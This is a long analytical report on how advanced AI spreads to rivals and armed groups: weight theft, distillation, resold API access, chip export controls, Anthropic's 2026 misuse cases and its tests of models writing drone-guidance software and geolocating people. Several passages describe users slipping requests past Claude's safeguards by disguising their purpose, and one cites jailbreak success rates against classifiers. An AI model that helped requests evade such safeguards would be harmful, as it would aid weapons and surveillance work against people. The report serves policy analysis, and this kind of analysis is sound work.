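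RAND lists 38 kinds of attack that could be used to steal model weights. Amateurs have carried out some of them many times, while others are probably feasible only for a handful of states. RAND concluded that protecting weights from the most capable attackers would take much more investment over the following years. A routine $10 million state operation costs 1 to 2 percent of what it would cost to rent the computing power for a training run the size of Grok 4's.

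Serving customers makes the weights harder to guard, because each group of chips that answers requests needs its own copy of them in memory. A developer that runs a trillion-weight model on 100,000 H100s, using 16 chips for each copy, has more than 6,000 copies in use, often in data centres that belong to another company.

The best-known losses of weights were leaks by people who already had access. LLaMA leaked after Meta shared it with researchers. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of one of the French developer's customers had posted a compressed version of a Mistral model in January 2024. In 2023 a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum and took details of the company's technology, but did not reach the systems where it builds its models, according to The New York Times. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets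 about the company's AI chips and data centres, which would help a rival train its own models. The small number of known cases is weak evidence that the weights of closed frontier models are safe, because an owner may never notice a theft.

Smaller military models are probably easier to steal. Anthropic reports that a hacking group whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage broke into companies in the drone supply chain and took the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, the package engineers need to build on it. The hackers spent several days reverse-engineering the kit and recovered the design, the list of hardware parts, the suppliers and details of an unannounced product. Anthropic could follow this because the group used Claude for the work. The company doesn't say whether the kit contained trained weights. But a drone maker is unlikely to have the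 defences of a frontier developer, and its software is more useful to an army at the front than a general chatbot.

### Resold access and stolen keys

Most people who want to use a closed model need only an account, not the weights, but Anthropic does not allow access from China, Russia or Iran. An underground trade sells access anyway. Some suppliers obtain accounts with false identities and fake or stolen credit cards. Others steal API keys, the codes that identify a company's software to the developer's service. Anyone who holds a key can use the model at that company's expense. Proxy operators, also called "transfer stations", pool thousands of these accounts and pass customers' requests through them. Some also record the conversations and sell the transcripts to developers that want training text.

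SenseTime bought such transcripts, according to Anthropic. MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company with no obvious link to it. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from MiniMax or other Chinese companies, and Anthropic infers that its purpose is to collect conversations. The proxy networks serve several customers at once. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and most of the accounts behind a fraud operation with fake dating apps also belonged to Chinese proxy networks.

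In one case that Anthropic describes, hackers stole a key during a break-in and used it in further attacks for about three weeks. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to another pool. These reports all come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in portraying the trade as large and criminal, and they omit the part of the trade it failed to detect.

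Resold access to a model still comes with the owner's safeguards. Zhipu tried to harvest Fable's hacking skills but gave up after Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American developer's best model, expressly because they judged their safeguards weaker.

The owner of a model can also read the requests sent to it. One user, whom Anthropic believes to be linked to China's People's Liberation Army, uploaded surveillance data about a single person, drawn from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military facilities. He thought he was using Moonshot's Kimi, but Moonshot had forwarded the request to Claude. DeepSeek likewise relayed requests from an IT operator working with data from an agency associated with Russia's Ministry of Defence, along with live credentials for a government database. Both men's data went without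 their knowledge to Anthropic, an American company that shares what it finds with the authorities where it thinks this appropriate.

### Cost, delay, quality and visibility

The entries for cost and delay are rough, and those for distillation and theft rest on few cases.

| | Cost to the recipient | Delay behind the best model on sale | Quality | What the owner sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Nothing for the file, a few hundred thousand dollars a year to run a very large model | About three to eight months | Complete model, safeguards removable | Nothing after the download |
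| Distillation | Possibly millions of dollars for answers, plus a base model and chips | Probably some months | Some of the teacher's abilities | The requests, if it recognises the accounts |
| Stolen weights | From almost nothing for an insider to millions for a state | None at first, then growing | Complete model, safeguards removable | Possibly nothing |
| Resold access | The price of use, sometimes on another person's card | None | Complete service, safeguards on | Every request, but not always who sent it |

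Secrecy may matter more to an army than getting a model a few months sooner. A staff that plans operations through a resold Claude account exposes its plans to Anthropic and loses access if Anthropic bans the account. Running an open-weight model on its own servers is safer, even if the model is slightly worse. A criminal who needs a model for only an afternoon can accept both risks.

These routes can also combine. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Xiaomi have all released open-weight models. If those models were trained partly on Claude's answers, as Anthropic says, some of Claude's abilities pass through a proxy network into a student model, and from there to anyone who downloads it. An armed group could gain some of an American model's abilities this way without ever having an account that Anthropic could close.

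## Can governments and companies keep chips and models from rivals?

Governments have concentrated on chips because they come from a handful of factories and border officials can stop shipments. A trained model's weights can be sent abroad over an ordinary internet connection.

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feeds data to them. The most advanced chip factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. The United States claims control over most of this chain through its foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to goods made abroad with certain American technology or equipment. Every advanced chip factory uses such equipment, so a chip that TSMC makes for a Chinese customer can need permission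 from Washington.

Countries also have to keep buying chips to keep up with their rivals. Suppose two countries start with equal computing power, and one triples its stock every year while the other can't buy any more. After two years, the second country has a ninth as much as the first. Export controls therefore have little effect at first and a larger one each year, as long as they keep blocking purchases.

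### From the first thresholds to the H200

The main American rules date from 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, began requiring licences to send advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. BIS rated chips by what it now calls total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 1,980 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The limit was 4,800, but a chip above it remained legal to export if its links to other chips were slow enough.

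Nvidia slowed the links between H100 chips and sold the result in China as the H800. DeepSeek reported training the base model behind R1 on 2,048 of them. Gupta and Reddie cite R1 as evidence that Chinese companies can train leading models on permitted chips. It is better evidence that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set its first threshold badly, because an H800 does the calculations used in training as fast as an H100. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2023) dropped the link-speed test a year after that threshold was set. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15 percent of the H100's total processing performance but plenty of fast memory. This made it poor for training but good for inference, which is often limited by memory speed.

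In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security also restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more chipmaking equipment. The aim was to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its efforts to build a domestic chip industry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. The Netherlands and Japan, which supply much of the equipment, had tightened their own controls in 2023. The Dutch company ASML has never shipped an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine to China.

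The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went furthest. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes licence requirements for chips worldwide and the first controls on the weights of closed models. The weight controls covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, of which there were very few, and exempted open-weight models. The rule also capped chip purchases by many friendly countries, including Poland and Switzerland. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and promised a replacement. It had not issued one a year later, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

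US policy on chip sales to China changed repeatedly. The administration blocked the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales, but Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the chip. On 8 December President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which calculates as fast as an H100 and has more memory. The chips would first enter the United States for laboratory testing, and a 25 percent tariff would presumably apply there, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits sales to China to half the volume shipped to American customers.

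Gupta and Reddie argue that the reversals happened because Washington never specified which military uses it wanted to prevent. As a result, nobody had to show that selling H200s was safe, and the argument turned to trade and industry. The tariff illustrates their point because it raises the price of an H200 without changing how the buyer uses it.

### The November 2026 rule on rented computing

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that an October 2023 rule prohibited shipping chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but left unclear whether renting out their computing power counted. BIS had earlier advised that the export rules do not cover providers of computing capacity, because they ship nothing to their users. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia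 and Thailand filled with American chips, and many of their customers were Chinese.

Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required a licence for chips if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo access to more than 12 million TPP. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit applies to a single data centre or to several that work as one. The rule also covers installed chips if their owner later rents them out this way. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days to keep serving them. Computing used only for qualifying commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products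 a user sees, can be exempt.

Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s. At the effective speed used earlier, a company with all of them would need about a month to match GPT-4's 2023 performance with later methods, and about 13 months for a run of 10²⁵ operations. A run the size of Grok 4's would take more than 50 years. Under the rule, a company could therefore train useful models but not frontier ones. Several unconnected data centres could each stay below the limit and still serve customers, but they would be of little use for one large training run.

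The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, except for customers headquartered in the United States. It also abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. The United States now has no export control written specifically for weights, though it still punishes theft. Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer charged in 2024, was convicted in January 2026 and sentenced to one year in September. In October the State Department sanctioned his start-up and MiraclePlus, a Chinese investor that the department said had financed the start-up, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. MiraclePlus denied having invested.

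Lawyers doubt that the new rule's legal basis is secure. BIS now says that renting chips to Chinese companies in this way has needed a licence since 2023, a position that Morrison Foerster calls contestable. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought existing law did not give it this power. The administration was also divided. The agency's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused the Commerce Department of slowing tougher controls, and that Trump replied that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had not wanted to worsen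 relations with China.

### How China responds

China can do little about American control of chip designs, but it dominates the supply of several materials that chip and weapon makers need. It began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium in 2023 and banned their sale to the United States in December 2024. In a trade truce in November 2025, China suspended that ban for a year, and the United States suspended for a year a rule that would have extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. China has since prolonged its suspension until 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026). Washington can still tighten its chip rules, but doing so risks a shortage of the materials China supplies.

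China has also begun to control exports of AI itself. In October 2026 it proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of restricted and prohibited exports. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) says the prohibited ones would include software that writes malicious code and alters it to escape detection, and large models trained on China's "core data" and offered as services. Exporters had to start registering such technologies immediately, though lawyers could not yet tell exactly which activities counted. New controls on drone-related items followed on 18 November and could affect Ukraine as well as the United States.

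Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry promised unspecified countermeasures if Washington persisted with its rule on rented computing. Two weeks later, Beijing imposed worldwide export controls on certain advanced robots and their parts. The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* does not present these controls as retaliation for the computing rule, but predicts that they will strain the truce, which expires in January.

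### Smuggled and rented chips

Smugglers generally buy chips for a company outside China and then send them on to China. In March 2026 the FBI arrested three people who had allegedly signed false declarations that an order of 750 servers, worth about $170 million, was not going to China, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. In another case, a US indictment describes people using hair dryers to move serial-number labels from real servers to dummies, so that inspectors would think the real ones were still there.

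The largest suspected case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out computing power in Southeast Asia. A Bloomberg investigation cited by Epoch AI suggests that Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it imported from Nvidia. The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026).

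Court cases cover only the smugglers who were caught, so researchers extrapolate from them to estimate the total. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Because smugglers have to both obtain chips and sell them, Epoch AI more recently made one estimate from evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and another from evidence of sales inside China, then compared the two. Its central estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the low end of its range is 290,000.

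Customs data provide a partial check that doesn't rely on indictments. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. At about $227,000 a server, the price in the FBI case, the difference would buy roughly 14,000 servers, or 113,000 chips if each server held eight. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling through Malaysia as one of several routes, but some of it could come from differences in how the two countries record goods in transit.

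Renting chips abroad may now matter as much to China as smuggling them in. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented overseas capacity could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the country's total, including rented capacity, at 2.8 million H100-equivalents (with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million), a quarter of which would be 700,000. Former OpenAI researcher Will DePue claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation after the H200, which cannot legally be exported to China. If he is right, the companies may have used chips smuggled into China or rented chips located abroad.

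### Did the controls buy time or speed up substitution?

Supporters of the controls say they have slowed China down, while critics say they have deprived American companies of a market and given China a reason to build its own chips sooner. Huang, whose company stood to gain from the sales, long argued that selling more in China would benefit the United States.

Chinese developers' statements support the first claim. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at below 20 percent. He also complained that serving customers used up most of the computing power. DeepSeek's report on its V3.2 model attributes gaps in the model's general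 knowledge to a smaller training budget. These companies want the controls lifted, which could lead them to overstate the shortage, but admitting that they are behind could also put off customers and investors.

China's domestic chips have not made up for the foreign chips that export controls block. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. Huawei plans large improvements by 2030, and its output is hard to observe. But if the controls had led China to replace foreign chips fast enough to defeat their purpose, Huawei's output should be rising relative to Nvidia's.

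American export controls have probably increased demand for Chinese chips. Beijing had been subsidising its chip industry since at least 2014, before the controls began, but Chinese companies that cannot count on Nvidia have a stronger reason to put up with Huawei's weaker software. A ban on chips alone would give Huawei a protected market. The controls on memory and chipmaking equipment limit how much of that market Huawei can supply, which makes them the more important half of the policy. Allowing H200 sales is unlikely to reverse the shift to Chinese chips, since Beijing can discourage purchases, as it did with the H20, whenever it wants to protect Huawei.

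How far the controls have set rivals back depends on whether one measures the quality of their models or the number of copies they can run. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail the leading closed ones by perhaps three to eight months, which is not much given that China has an eighth of the world's computing power. Distillation, published methods and smuggled chips help keep that lag short. The hardware gap has a clearer effect on how many copies of a good model a country can run. An army that wants thousands of agents working at once needs inference capacity, and better training methods only partly make up for a lack of it.

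None of this affects the small detectors on drones, which run on parts far below any threshold that BIS has set.

### What the owners of closed models can do

The owner of a closed model can refuse a customer without asking a government. Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their models in China, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by Chinese ones. Since April 2025 OpenAI has required organisations to verify themselves with government-issued ID before using some of its advanced models through its API. These checks keep out companies that care about their contracts but are much less effective against resellers who use stolen credentials or a shell company.

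A classifier is a smaller model that checks each request, and often the answer, and blocks those it rates as dangerous. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that classifiers designed to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons had cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attempts to get past Claude's safeguards from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. At that rate, someone who made 20 independent attempts would still have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough estimate. Twenty blocked requests in a row should attract attention, so classifiers work much better if someone monitors the accounts.

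Requests for help with conventional weapons are harder to classify. Instructions for making a nerve agent are distinctive, but code that keeps a moving car in the middle of a camera picture is much the same for a sports broadcaster and an attack drone. The classifier has to infer the purpose from what the user writes, and users can lie, as the Vals AI researchers did when they called their battlefield a video game.

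Anthropic's October 2026 rules against building targeting or fire-control software make clearer what is prohibited, but they don't solve the problem of detecting violations. They do give Anthropic firmer grounds for closing an account once it has found one.

Banning users after detecting misuse has two weaknesses. Banned users return under other names, as Alibaba did, and Anthropic acknowledges that persistent attackers keep trying to get around its safeguards. A ban also can't take back what a user has already made. Malware on a victim's computer and a finished tracking program on a drone both run without Claude. The people who made them lose only Claude's help with the next version, until they find another model.

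Anthropic found that a Russian espionage group had set up agents that rewrote its malware whenever a security product detected it. A ban does more harm to a group like this, because it relied on continuous access to the model. Anthropic also reports that it found no misuse of its stronger Fable and Mythos models except in one distillation case, and partly credits their additional safeguards. The result may also be due to how few people had access to Mythos, or the company may have missed some misuse.

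### The dispute over open weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer block a country, filter requests or close accounts, and users can modify the model to remove its refusals. This is the strongest argument for restricting publication. Waiting even a year after a closed release to publish the weights would give software companies and hospitals more time to prepare.

Most advocates of open weights accept that releasing them carries risks, but want restrictions to be based on the risk added beyond what people can already do with search engines or other models. The US Commerce Department took this view in 2024, when it found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government keep watching for such evidence. Open models also give buyers an alternative to the few frontier developers and their terms. Hospitals and armed forces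 can run an open model without sending their data to anyone else. Security researchers can examine it, and defenders can use it to analyse malicious code that a closed model's filters might block.

Independence matters to allies as well. Singapore, a close partner of the United States, had three days' notice before the November chip rule took effect. A government whose planning staff uses a closed American model could lose it just as quickly if Washington changes a rule or if the owner objects to how the staff uses it, as happened when Microsoft cut off the Israeli unit. An open-weight model would keep working, although the chips to run it might still need an American licence.

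For the United States, the dispute is now also about Chinese models. Developers in China worry that Washington will restrict or ban their open-weight models, according to a source at a leading Chinese laboratory who spoke to Nikkei Asia, Singh reports. Security could be one reason for a ban, because a developer could train a model to misbehave in rare circumstances that buyers would be unlikely to test. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. A ban could keep these models out of American government systems and companies, but criminals and foreign armies would still have them.

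Restricting American releases runs into the same difficulty. As long as Chinese developers publish models a few months behind the frontier, an American company that withholds its weights denies an attacker very little and loses foreign customers to Chinese competitors. The case for restriction would be much stronger if China also stopped publishing its best models. China's October proposals cover some large models and agents, but Beijing has not said it intends to end open releases.

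## Can models replace the engineers and analysts that a small armed group lacks?

An armed group that has a good model, open or closed, still has to turn its answers into a weapon that works. The most detailed public record of attempts to do this is the misuse report that Anthropic published on 10 September 2026. It describes six cases in which users worked on conventional weapons or gathered information and supplies for them: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. It also describes an Iran-linked user who compiled targeting material. Anthropic found these users by examining the use of its own service, and no outsider has published a check of its account. Because Anthropic picked the most notable cases, they are weak evidence of how common such use is.

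### A failed rocket test in Yemen

A cell in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a multi-stage ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. Its members used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in place of software engineers to write guidance and control software. They ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Claude's safeguards blocked many of their requests, but the members got others through by disguising what they were building.

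The cell test-launched the guided rocket, but the launch appears to have failed. Within hours, members went back to Claude to find out why. Anthropic has no evidence that they ever fielded a working weapon, but it saw only the work that passed through Claude. It can't tell whether the software caused the failure, or how far physical work on the two missile projects had got. The cell had also built simulation tools that run without Claude, so it could continue some of the work after Anthropic closed its accounts.

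Anthropic did not name the group. Arab News' *Yemen's Houthis used Claude AI to build guided weapons* says the case likely involves the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen. If so, the group already had weapons expertise. The Korea Times' *How are Yemen's Houthis attacking Saudi Arabia so effectively?* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Iran has supplied the Houthis with weapons, money and training for more than a decade. Andreas Krieg, a security researcher at King's College London, said Iran's Revolutionary Guards and the Lebanese group Hezbollah first taught them about missile systems, and former Yemeni military engineers and locally trained specialists then built on that knowledge.

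In October, a month after Anthropic's report, Houthi missiles and drones flew more than 1,000 kilometres to hit Riyadh's main airport, according to The Korea Times' *Saudis probe how defense systems failed to stop deadly Houthi attack* (2026). There is no evidence connecting the attack with Claude. The Houthis have had long-range weapons for almost a decade and attacked Riyadh in 2017, the defence analyst Federico Borsari said in Freedom Bunker's *Why Have Saudi Air Defenses Failed To Intercept Houthi Missiles?* (2026), a repost of a Middle East Eye article. He said it was hard to tell whether they had used anything new.

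People who work in security disagree about how much the cell gained. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Using AI for Weapons Development*, expects more cases like this one because "AI systems democratize expertise and capability". One of his readers, Clive Robinson, replied that guiding a drone or rocket with the kind of electronics found in a phone is a second-year undergraduate project, and that university rocket clubs already do it with cheap computers. If he is right, the cell could have found the skill elsewhere, and Claude mainly saved it time and the need to recruit. His comparison fits the rocket's basic controls better than homing on a target, which student clubs rarely attempt, and it does not cover a 2,000-kilometre missile.

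### A drone swarm on a workbench in Russia

The Russian developers were probably a small team of freelancers with ties to a regional university. From mid-May 2026 they used Claude Code to write software for a swarm of FPV attack drones. The software was meant to let the drones choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. The developers tested it in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic does not report that they flew any drones with it.

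The team trained a vision model on Ukrainian combat footage that it had collected online and sorted into "enemy" and "friendly". This was probably the weakest part of the project, since Ukrainian developers with far more footage had failed to build software that could distinguish Russian soldiers from Ukrainian ones. The freelancers claimed to have money from Russia's defence ministry and two state technology funds, but Anthropic could not verify this. Eight of their nine accounts did only ordinary freelance work.

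Unusually, a few freelancers attempted the whole software system within months, from coordinating the swarm to the final approach. Anthropic's account doesn't establish whether the parts would have worked together in the air. The design was not new, since Russia's arms industry had probably already fielded a drone that picks its own targets.

### Users with a government behind them

The two Chinese developers had more resources than any small armed group. One built a suite of about 16 software modules for jamming radars and suppressing air defences, and produced 12 versions of it. The software ranked an opponent's radars, missile batteries and command posts by value and vulnerability, and planned the order in which to attack them over several days. Midway through the project, the developer changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic linked the account to Chinese research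 institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Science, and concluded that the developer was a defence researcher. The software ran on a computer, but outsiders don't know whether a military unit has adopted it or whether its assumptions about Taiwanese radars are correct.

The other Chinese user was developing a system to intercept torpedoes and used Claude mostly for office work. Claude drafted a specification for the fire-control system and a proposal of more than 200 pages, then acted as a hostile expert reviewer so that the user could improve the next draft. It also helped write parts of the fire-control software and a plan to test it. Anthropic thinks the user worked with a Chinese arms manufacturer that wanted to sell to the navy, but could not identify the company. It is not known whether the navy accepted the proposal or whether the interceptor exists.

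The Iran-linked user compiled handbooks on US naval forces in the region from public sources. The handbooks listed American personnel named in captions on military photographs, identifiers that ships and aircraft broadcast, websites that revealed naval movements, and known software flaws in shipboard equipment. The same account did software work for Iranian state systems, which suggests the user was a contractor, though Anthropic doesn't identify them. It is also unclear whether Iranian forces received the handbooks. A ship travelling at 20 knots covers 37 kilometres in an hour, so a position taken from public data helps a missile crew only if it is very recent.

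In another case, one person did the engineering work of a whole team. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes how a single subscriber, whom Anthropic believes to be a consultant in Bamako, Mali, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the country's state intelligence service. The platform covered all three mobile operators and roughly 25 million SIM cards. It ran on local models, so closing the account did not shut it down. However, the customer was a state that had access to the operators' data, and an armed group with the same software would have had no call records to put into it.

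Anthropic says that all four groups of weapons developers used Claude for hardware and firmware that they already understood and could obtain. In these cases the model seems to have replaced programmers, report writers and researchers on projects that had other specialists.

### Can a model write guidance software by itself?

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tests part of this work. The company gave four of its own models and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 a written brief and a simulated small quadcopter, with wind and sensor noise.

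In the main test, each launch began in the air, 300 to 450 metres from a vehicle. The simulator marked the vehicle in the first camera frame, much as a Ukrainian pilot locks on before the software takes over. The model's code then had 90 seconds to steer the drone into the vehicle. After each launch, the model received the result, the camera pictures and the flight data. It could then change its code and launch again, with up to 12 launches per trial. Anthropic ran five trials in each of nine settings, so every model had 60 launches per setting and 540 in total. The table shows the share of launches that hit.

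| Target | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked, brightly coloured car | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
| Same car at steady road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Car in dull colours | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All nine settings | 20% | 13% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.7% |

None of the models could consistently hit a car that was camouflaged, taking evasive action or surrounded by decoys. An enemy who knows that drones are around can be expected to use these tactics.

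These rates include a model's early launches, when its code was at its worst, so they understate how well the finished software flew. The 12 launches in a trial build on one another, so each setting has only five independent attempts. That is enough to distinguish a rate of 80 percent from one of 5 percent, but the difference between the two Mythos models on the parked car could easily be chance.

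Opus 5, which Anthropic sells to the public, did better than the restricted Mythos models. Anthropic attributes this largely to the way Opus 5 worked. As a careful engineer would, it made small changes between launches and built a rough simulation of the drone to check its software before using up a launch. Mythos Preview rewrote about a quarter of its code between launches, and no other model built its own simulation.

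Two further tests had similar results. When the drone had to drop a weight on a stationary target, all five models landed it within five metres on at least 83 percent of flights. With a weaving target and gusting wind, Opus 5 did so on 28 percent of flights and the others on 7 percent or less. In the navigation test, four of the models flew the route reliably with genuine satellite signals. When the signals dropped out, the drone still arrived within five metres about a third of the time with Opus 5's software, but ended up more than 100 metres away with Kimi K3's and Sonnet 5's. No model succeeded in the hardest setting, which combined several kinds of false signal.

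Anthropic regards the results as a lower bound, because the models lacked internet access, ready-made software and a human partner to spot their mistakes, all of which a real team would have. But the simulated pictures were far simpler than a real camera's, and the company accepts that nothing replaces testing on hardware. Losing track of the target was the main cause of failure in the difficult settings. Here the test was harder than reality, because a group that can buy a ready-made guidance module, like those on Ukrainian drones, has less need for a model that writes such software.

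The larger gap is that Anthropic did not measure uplift, meaning how much more people achieve with a model than without it. Measuring it would take two comparable teams of engineers, only one with access to Claude. Anthropic instead cites its misuse cases as proof of "real actors successfully using models for this kind of work". "Successfully" overstates the results, since the one weapon known to have reached a field test apparently failed.

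Anthropic also has a stake in the findings. It tested its own models and a Chinese rival's, but none from OpenAI or Google. It used the results to argue for safeguards on open-weight models and, as it had before, for protecting the democracies' lead in chips. But Anthropic's own models ranked as the most capable at weapons work, which is awkward for a company that presents itself as cautious. Since Kimi K3's weights are public, an outside laboratory with a copy of the simulator could check at least that model's results.

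### Finding people from photographs and posts

Armed groups also lack analysts. Models may replace more of an analyst's work than an engineer's, because much of it consists of reading text and examining images. Anthropic gave models 6,000 photographs from Flickr and asked where each was taken. The models could not search the web or see the location data attached to the pictures.

For a human comparison, the company used published results from GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess their location from street-level images. In the table, half of the guesses landed within the median error of the true location.

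| | Median error | Guesses within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% |
| GeoGuessr Champion Division (top 0.01% of players) | 151 km | Not reported |
| GeoGuessr Master Division | 174 km | Not reported |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |
| GeoGuessr Gold Division | 1,714 km | Not reported |

The comparison is rough, because the players saw different pictures and could turn and move around in the scene. It supports the claim that the best models are about as good as expert players, but not an exact ranking. The share of guesses within one kilometre matters more to an armed group, since a guess that is off by 37 kilometres doesn't help anyone find a person. Kimi K3, which anyone can download, placed one photograph in six within a kilometre of its true location.

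In a second test, models had to work out where Twitter users lived from a week of their posts. The posts came from a 2010 research collection with names removed, and the models could search the web. For 1,697 users, the median error was about 20 kilometres for Mythos Preview and 26 for Kimi K3, compared with 727 for always guessing New York. Anthropic reports no human result for comparison. To check whether the models had memorised the collection, Anthropic gave them only the pseudonyms of 185 users, and they did no better than the New York guess.

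At least one of six models placed 135 of the users, or 8 percent, within a kilometre of home. Most of those had named a dormitory, a street or a local venue in their posts. The models located only 17 through subtler clues such as slang, local radio stations or sports teams, and Anthropic considers the remaining 23 mostly lucky guesses. An analyst would have found many of the same clues, but would have needed to read everything, and this reading is where the models save the most labour. In a test on linking accounts that belong to the same person, the typical case had 37,000 words, which would take a person about two and a half hours to read. Mythos Preview finished its assessment in about 11 minutes. The posts in that test were artificial, which probably made them easier to sort than real ones.

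According to The Next Web, Anthropic found a Chinese intelligence unit for religious affairs that had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, which now produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. The unit could already collect data on the people it watched, but a small armed group would have to rely on what its targets post or what it can buy. Anthropic notes that its tests concern people in cities and do not cover finding a moving target on a battlefield in near-real time.

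### Help for the skilled and help for beginners

The same help from a model can matter a great deal to one group and hardly at all to another. Suppose a weapon requires five steps, such as getting materials, building, programming, testing and launching, and a group has to succeed at all of them. Beginners with a 30 percent chance at each step would succeed 0.24 percent of the time (0.3⁵). If a model raises their chance at programming to 90 percent, they would succeed 0.7 percent of the time. An experienced group with a 30 percent chance at programming and 90 percent at every other step would go from about 20 percent to 59 percent with the same help. The model triples both groups' chances, but only the experienced group becomes likely to succeed.

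The numbers are invented, but the misuse cases fit the pattern. The Yemeni cell had a rocket but lacked programmers. A separate part of Anthropic's report, on biology, describes five cases, all involving working scientists whom the company does not accuse of intending harm. In one, Anthropic judged that Claude had given mostly clerical help, partly because the company's filters had restricted the user to older, weaker models. Beginners may also have tried and been refused, or Anthropic may not have found their attempts interesting enough to write up.

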